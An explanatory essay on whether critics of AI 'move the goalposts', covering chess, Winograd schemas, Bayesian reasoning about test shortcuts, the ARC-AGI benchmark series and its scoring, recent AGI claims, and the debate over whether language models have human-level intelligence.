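A designer who states in advance what a test measures, as on a Theory Trace Card, makes it harder to reinterpret the test once the results are in. Many people in AI think sceptics routinely reinterpret tests, dismissing each one as soon as a machine passes it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked in about 1970 that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. The tendency to stop counting an achievement as intelligence once a machine has matched it is now called the AI effect.

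People who accuse a sceptic of changing a standard once a machine meets it usually call this moving the goalposts. The charge is fair only if the same person accepted a test as good evidence of an ability and then rejected it *because* a machine passed. If one writer said in 1960 that chess required intelligence, and another says in 2026 that conversation doesn't, the standard seems to have moved although neither of them changed their mind.

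### Chess and Winograd schemas

Some researchers treated chess as a test. In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Alan Turing thought chess might be a good place to start, but he proposed conversation as the test.

The best-known change of mind is Douglas Hofstadter's. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he predicted that no program built only for chess would beat everyone. He thought a program that could would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a full match the next year.

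Hofstadter had accepted the test and then gave it up after a machine succeeded, but he had a good reason. His prediction implied that playing chess at champion level requires many other abilities. Deep Blue showed that this was false, because it could do nothing else and its designers could explain its success by a search through some 200 million positions a second.

Winograd schemas are a less clear case. Each is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and the same sentence with "small" in place of "big". The reader has to say what "it" refers to, and the answer depends on which word is used. In 2012, Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test made of these questions. They wrote that anything that answered a series of them correctly, without hints from the wording, was very probably thinking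 in the full sense we usually reserve for people.

By 2019, a language model could answer about 90% of a standard set. Davis and Morgenstern later joined other researchers in declaring the test defeated, but they denied that the models had shown human-like common sense. This time the same people had endorsed the test and then withdrawn their endorsement. But other teams had meanwhile found that some questions contained hints to the answer. In "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", a model can choose the racecar because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Models also did worse when they had to get both sentences of a pair right to score. The 2012 proposal had excluded questions with such hints, so Davis and Morgenstern were largely applying their original condition. That evidence concerned the models of the time, and dismissing a newer model's success would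 require showing that it used the same hints.

### An experiment on human nature

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin wanted to know whether advances in AI change people's criteria for being human. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they had noticed that conversations about the Go program AlphaGo soon turned to what AI still couldn't do.

Santoro and Monin's five studies had 5,111 participants in total. In the first, 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were on 20 attributes. The researchers had chosen ten that AI shares with people, such as using logic and language, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour or feeling love. Participants rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was much smaller for the shared attributes.

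The other four studies were experiments. In one, half of about 800 participants read an article about the AI revolution and half read one about trees. They all then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. The result was the same when the researchers simply told participants that AI was improving.

Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade logic, language and the other shared attributes, but they report in their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that this did not happen. They give the direction of the effect but not its size. An experiment with 800 people has about a four in five chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.2 standard deviations, so even a reliable result could reflect only a slight change in opinion.

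Santoro and Monin call their finding "the AI effect", but it differs from the tendency Tesler joked about. Participants didn't judge any test of machines, and they could come to see love as more essential to being human without changing their view of what success at chess shows. The closest parallel would have been to rate logic as less essential after machines became good at it, but participants didn't do that. The experiments took place before ChatGPT made language models familiar, so people might react differently now.

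### When a pass is a reason to doubt the test

Probability theory can show when it is reasonable to change one's mind about a test. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain ability. A model with the ability would pass her test with probability 0.9, and one without it would pass with probability 0.05. If the model passes, Bayes' theorem gives

probability of the ability = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.67

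She then learns that the test has a shortcut, perhaps because many of the questions are on the web, and that a model without the ability would pass with probability 0.6. The result becomes

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.14

The model's score is the same, but she should now be only slightly more confident than she was before the test. Her standard hasn't changed, since a pass on a test without the shortcut would still convince her.

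It is harder to say what she should think if nobody has found a shortcut. Suppose she thought before the test that there was a 20% chance one existed. A model without the ability would then have a 16% chance of passing (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05). If the model passes, the probability that a shortcut exists rises from 20% to 54%, and the probability that the model has the ability rises from 10% to 38%.

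Sceptics are therefore right that a surprising pass is a reason to trust a test less. But they should also raise their probability that the model has the ability, rather than leave it at 10%.

This mistake matters more when it is repeated. If a model passes ten different tests, each with a shortcut as bad as the one above, the passes together raise the probability from 10% to 87% if the shortcuts are unrelated, even though each pass alone is weak evidence. They raise it much less if one shortcut, such as having read the answers, explains them all. A sceptic who explains away each pass separately should therefore say whether the explanations have a common cause.

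People can also revise a test because they notice something about the ability that they had overlooked. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay by gus1365199, gives an example from a class on friendship with chatbots. Thinking about chatbots made a student realise that she expected the friends she knew only through text to meet her if they were ever nearby. This is a fair reason to doubt that text alone is enough for friendship, provided she also thinks less of human friendships that lack this expectation.

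Three signs suggest that a revision is unfair:

- The critic has no evidence of a shortcut apart from the fact that a machine passed.
- The critic rejects the old test without naming a new one that a machine could pass.
- The critic still trusts the old test for people.

The last sign is weak by itself, because an exam that catches every human misunderstanding may miss one that only a model has. But a critic who makes this argument should be able to describe a mistake that a model with such a misunderstanding would make. If a model's errors would do more harm, that may also justify a stricter pass mark, but it is no reason to deny what the model has already done.

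gus1365199 draws a similar distinction from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune there. Defenders of an Earth-centred universe kept adding circles to the planets' paths to fit what they had already seen. In the same way, a critic of AI can respond to a pass with a new prediction that might fail, or with an excuse that only covers the latest result.

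### A standard designed to move

ARC Prize plans to introduce harder versions of ARC-AGI, its series of puzzle benchmarks, as models improve. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and each version is meant to measure part of the remaining gap between models and that standard. When it launched the third version, ARC Prize said that a top score would not prove that a model was AGI.

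The first two versions consist of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that every task has a different rule and requires only basic knowledge, such as simple counting, that children usually have before age four. The third version uses games without instructions.

| Version | Launched | Early score | Later score |
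|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 5% | About 80% (OpenAI's o3, late 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (best competition entry, 2025) | 91% (best competition entry, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 81% (Claude Fable 5.2, standard harness, December 2026) |

ARC Prize passes most of the checks for a fair revision of its test. It was already testing a preview of the third version in August 2025, and in December it described the second as still undefeated, so it did not create the new version because a model had passed the old one. It also had evidence of a shortcut, since one model had probably seen ARC puzzles in training. In 2025, its analysts noticed that the model's written reasoning referred to the right colours, although the puzzles represented colours as numbers and the prompt did not mention colours.

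#### How the games are scored against people

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that ARC-AGI-3 compares a model's moves on each level with those of people who were new to the game. A model scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as this human baseline.

About 500 members of the public played the games. In its analysis of GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's baseline is the median number of actions among those who completed a level. This excludes people who gave up, so the baseline is somewhat better than a typical player's result. At the launch, a critic who posts as scaling01 described a much harsher rule, in which the baseline was the second-best person and the score was the square of the model's relative efficiency.

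Suppose the median player finishes a level in 20 actions and the second-best player in 10. A model that takes 20 actions matches the median player, but under the rule scaling01 described it would score (10/20)², or 25%. Readers could easily take that 25% to mean the model was far worse than ordinary people. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve all the games could also mislead them, because it means that every game is solvable, not that everyone can solve it.

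ARC Prize also wrongly predicted that models would keep needing more actions than people even after they could solve the games. With the adapter that preserved its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize reported this result and said that Astra had met the standard set by the third version.

#### The latest results and the next version

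According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), four teams scored above 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in this year's competition. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% with the adapter. It scored 70.3% with the standard harness, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%.

ARC Prize plans to launch a fourth version of its benchmark in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. If there is always another version, the series could continue indefinitely without anyone conceding that a machine had succeeded. In December 2024, François Chollet, who created the benchmark, suggested a stopping point. He said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

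The first three versions fit this rule because untrained people could solve the puzzles. A test of invention may not, since most people rarely have an original idea. If ordinary people do well on the fourth version and models fail, ARC Prize will have found another gap of the kind it set out to measure. But if only exceptional people do well, it will have raised its standard from what most people can do to what a few can.

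### When people lower the bar

Standards can also become easier to meet. In 1956, the founders of the field used "artificial intelligence" to mean machines with the full range of human intelligence. By about 2000, people were using it for spam filters, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. Some people were therefore calling spam filters intelligent while others denied that chess programs, which are much more complex, were intelligent. A group of researchers then adopted "artificial general intelligence" to recover the original ambition.

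"AGI" may now be going the same way. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. For years the definition had legal consequences, because some of Microsoft's rights under its agreement with OpenAI depended on whether AGI existed. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) describes how this changed. Under the October 2025 terms, an independent panel of experts had to confirm any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, and OpenAI would then stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. In April 2026, the companies replaced this arrangement with fixed dates, and revenue sharing now runs until 2030.

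When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era. When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that AGI was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a concept connected with the company's mission. Three days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived.

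AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of paid work, yet the company reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, another test of office work.

Brockman gave a personal opinion, and he may be right under some reasonable definition. But he made the same kind of mistake as a sceptic who rejects a test without naming another. Under the 2025 agreement, both companies had a financial interest in the verdict, and a panel would have had to state the evidence. Once nothing in the contract depended on AGI, Brockman could say it had arrived without anyone having to check.

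A change in test conditions can also make a standard easier to meet while its definition stays the same. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the 7.8% of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Astra had an adapter. With the standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

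Some people set a low standard for AGI from the start. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* treated generality as the key property of AGI and said that models far weaker than Astra had already achieved it. This definition may seem too easy to meet, but it would be unfair to accuse its supporters of changing it to suit the latest model.

### The dispute over human-level intelligence

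In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence. In their comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, they also argued that many people deny this because they demand more of machines than of people.

They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, though there are clear cases on both sides. For example, people have general intelligence, but a pocket calculator doesn't, even if it is very good at arithmetic.

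They then rule out some demands that no person meets. Nobody knows everything or can do every task, and even experts make mistakes. We judge that other people are intelligent from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues think we should judge models in the same way. Johnson, writing for the university, describes the three levels of evidence they use:

1. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy, as in the Turing test.
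2. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields.
3. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve.

Chen and colleagues say models have reached the first two levels, which is more than we ask of most people. They conclude that current models have general intelligence to the extent that individual humans do. They accuse some sceptics of always predicting that models will fail just beyond what they have already achieved, and call this a "dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

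#### Whether the critics moved the goalposts

The accusation is fair to a critic who has made a series of failed predictions and is no less confident after each one, but not to everyone who rejects the conclusion. A philosopher who has always held that behaviour is not enough has no reason to change that view when a model behaves well. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a reply on Daily Nous, makes the same objection about look-up tables that Ned Block made in 1981, long before any program could hold a convincing conversation.

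Maudlin also argues that what we know about a system should affect what we infer from its behaviour. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that people have been making convincing imitations. Similarly, a good essay from a model trained on millions of essays may be weaker evidence of understanding than a good essay from a student.

As with shortcuts, a pass is weaker evidence if training makes a system without the ability more likely to pass. But weaker evidence can still add up, and a critic has to explain how a particular kind of training would produce success on the task. Maudlin goes further and denies that any output could be enough by itself, which is a claim about what intelligence is.

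#### Whether people and models are both black boxes

Chen and colleagues' central comparison treats people and models as two black boxes to be judged by their outputs. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, replies that only the human mind is a black box. He argues that because we built language models and know that they work by predicting tokens, we can explain their behaviour without supposing that they understand anything. To establish AGI, he says, someone would need to show that this known mechanism cannot fully account for what a system does.

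He is right that we know much more about how a model came to exist than about how a mind did. But knowing that a model predicts tokens doesn't tell us how it predicts them. It might recall a sentence or work out a sum. Leon Bergen, one of the four scholars, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, likewise argue that people who call models "just next-token predictors" still need to show why this means models fall short of real cognition.

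Vannacci's requirement also seems impossible to meet. A machine's mechanism accounts for everything it does, and that would be true even of a machine that exactly reproduced a human brain. If neuroscientists fully explained how brains produce behaviour, the same reasoning would imply that people had never been intelligent. A more workable requirement would be evidence about *which* mechanism a model uses, since only some mechanisms would fail on new problems.

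#### Whether Chen and colleagues lowered the bar

Other critics think the definition of general intelligence changes during the argument. Chen and colleagues define it by the tasks humans can do, but they dismiss the demand for a body as anthropocentric bias. They point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent, and that we would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it answered our questions by radio. Daniel Story replies on Daily Nous that such an alien might be intelligent and still fail to meet their definition, because controlling a body is one of the cognitive tasks humans perform.

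Chen and colleagues could answer that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions. They would then have to say how many exceptions they allow and why movement is one of them. Otherwise, readers could suspect them of leaving out tasks that models do badly, just as Chen and colleagues suspect sceptics of adding such tasks.

They also set aside the speed of learning. They say a chess master who needed ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who needed a single year. ARC Prize makes efficient learning part of its definition of AGI, so the difference in learning time would matter under that definition. More test results would not settle the disagreement, because the two sides could already agree on how well a model plays and how much practice it needed.

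#### Whether the question has an answer

*Turing cycles*, a short reply on a philosophy blog, objects to the question of whether a model has human-level intelligence. It describes such intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities" that happen to go together in people, so the question may have no better answer than "in some ways yes, in some ways no". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compares the dispute to psychologists' disagreement over whether a single general ability underlies people's scores on different tests.

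Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some people doubt that even humans have general intelligence, but they set this view aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. Their main claim depends on the assumption that general intelligence exists, but a reader can accept their argument that models can solve problems in many fields without making that assumption or combining those abilities into one verdict.

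The participants therefore disagree partly about facts and partly about standards:

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do models solve problems unlike those in their training data? | Fact | New problems, with checks for memorised answers |
| Do models reach their answers by methods that work in new situations? | Fact | Altered tasks and evidence from inside the model |
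| Does general intelligence require a body, goals of one's own or fast learning? | Standard | A reason for the requirement that applies equally to people |
| Can behaviour alone establish intelligence? | Standard | Philosophical argument about what intelligence is |
| Is general intelligence one ability? | Both | Evidence of how abilities vary together, and a decision about how closely they must do so |

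Some of the facts in dispute have changed since the comment appeared. Chen and colleagues put revolutionary discovery at the third level, beyond what they claimed for models. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. It is now very hard to argue that models can only repeat or rearrange what people have already written. Someone who thinks general intelligence requires a body, or goals of one's own, can accept the proof and still deny that Claude is generally intelligent.
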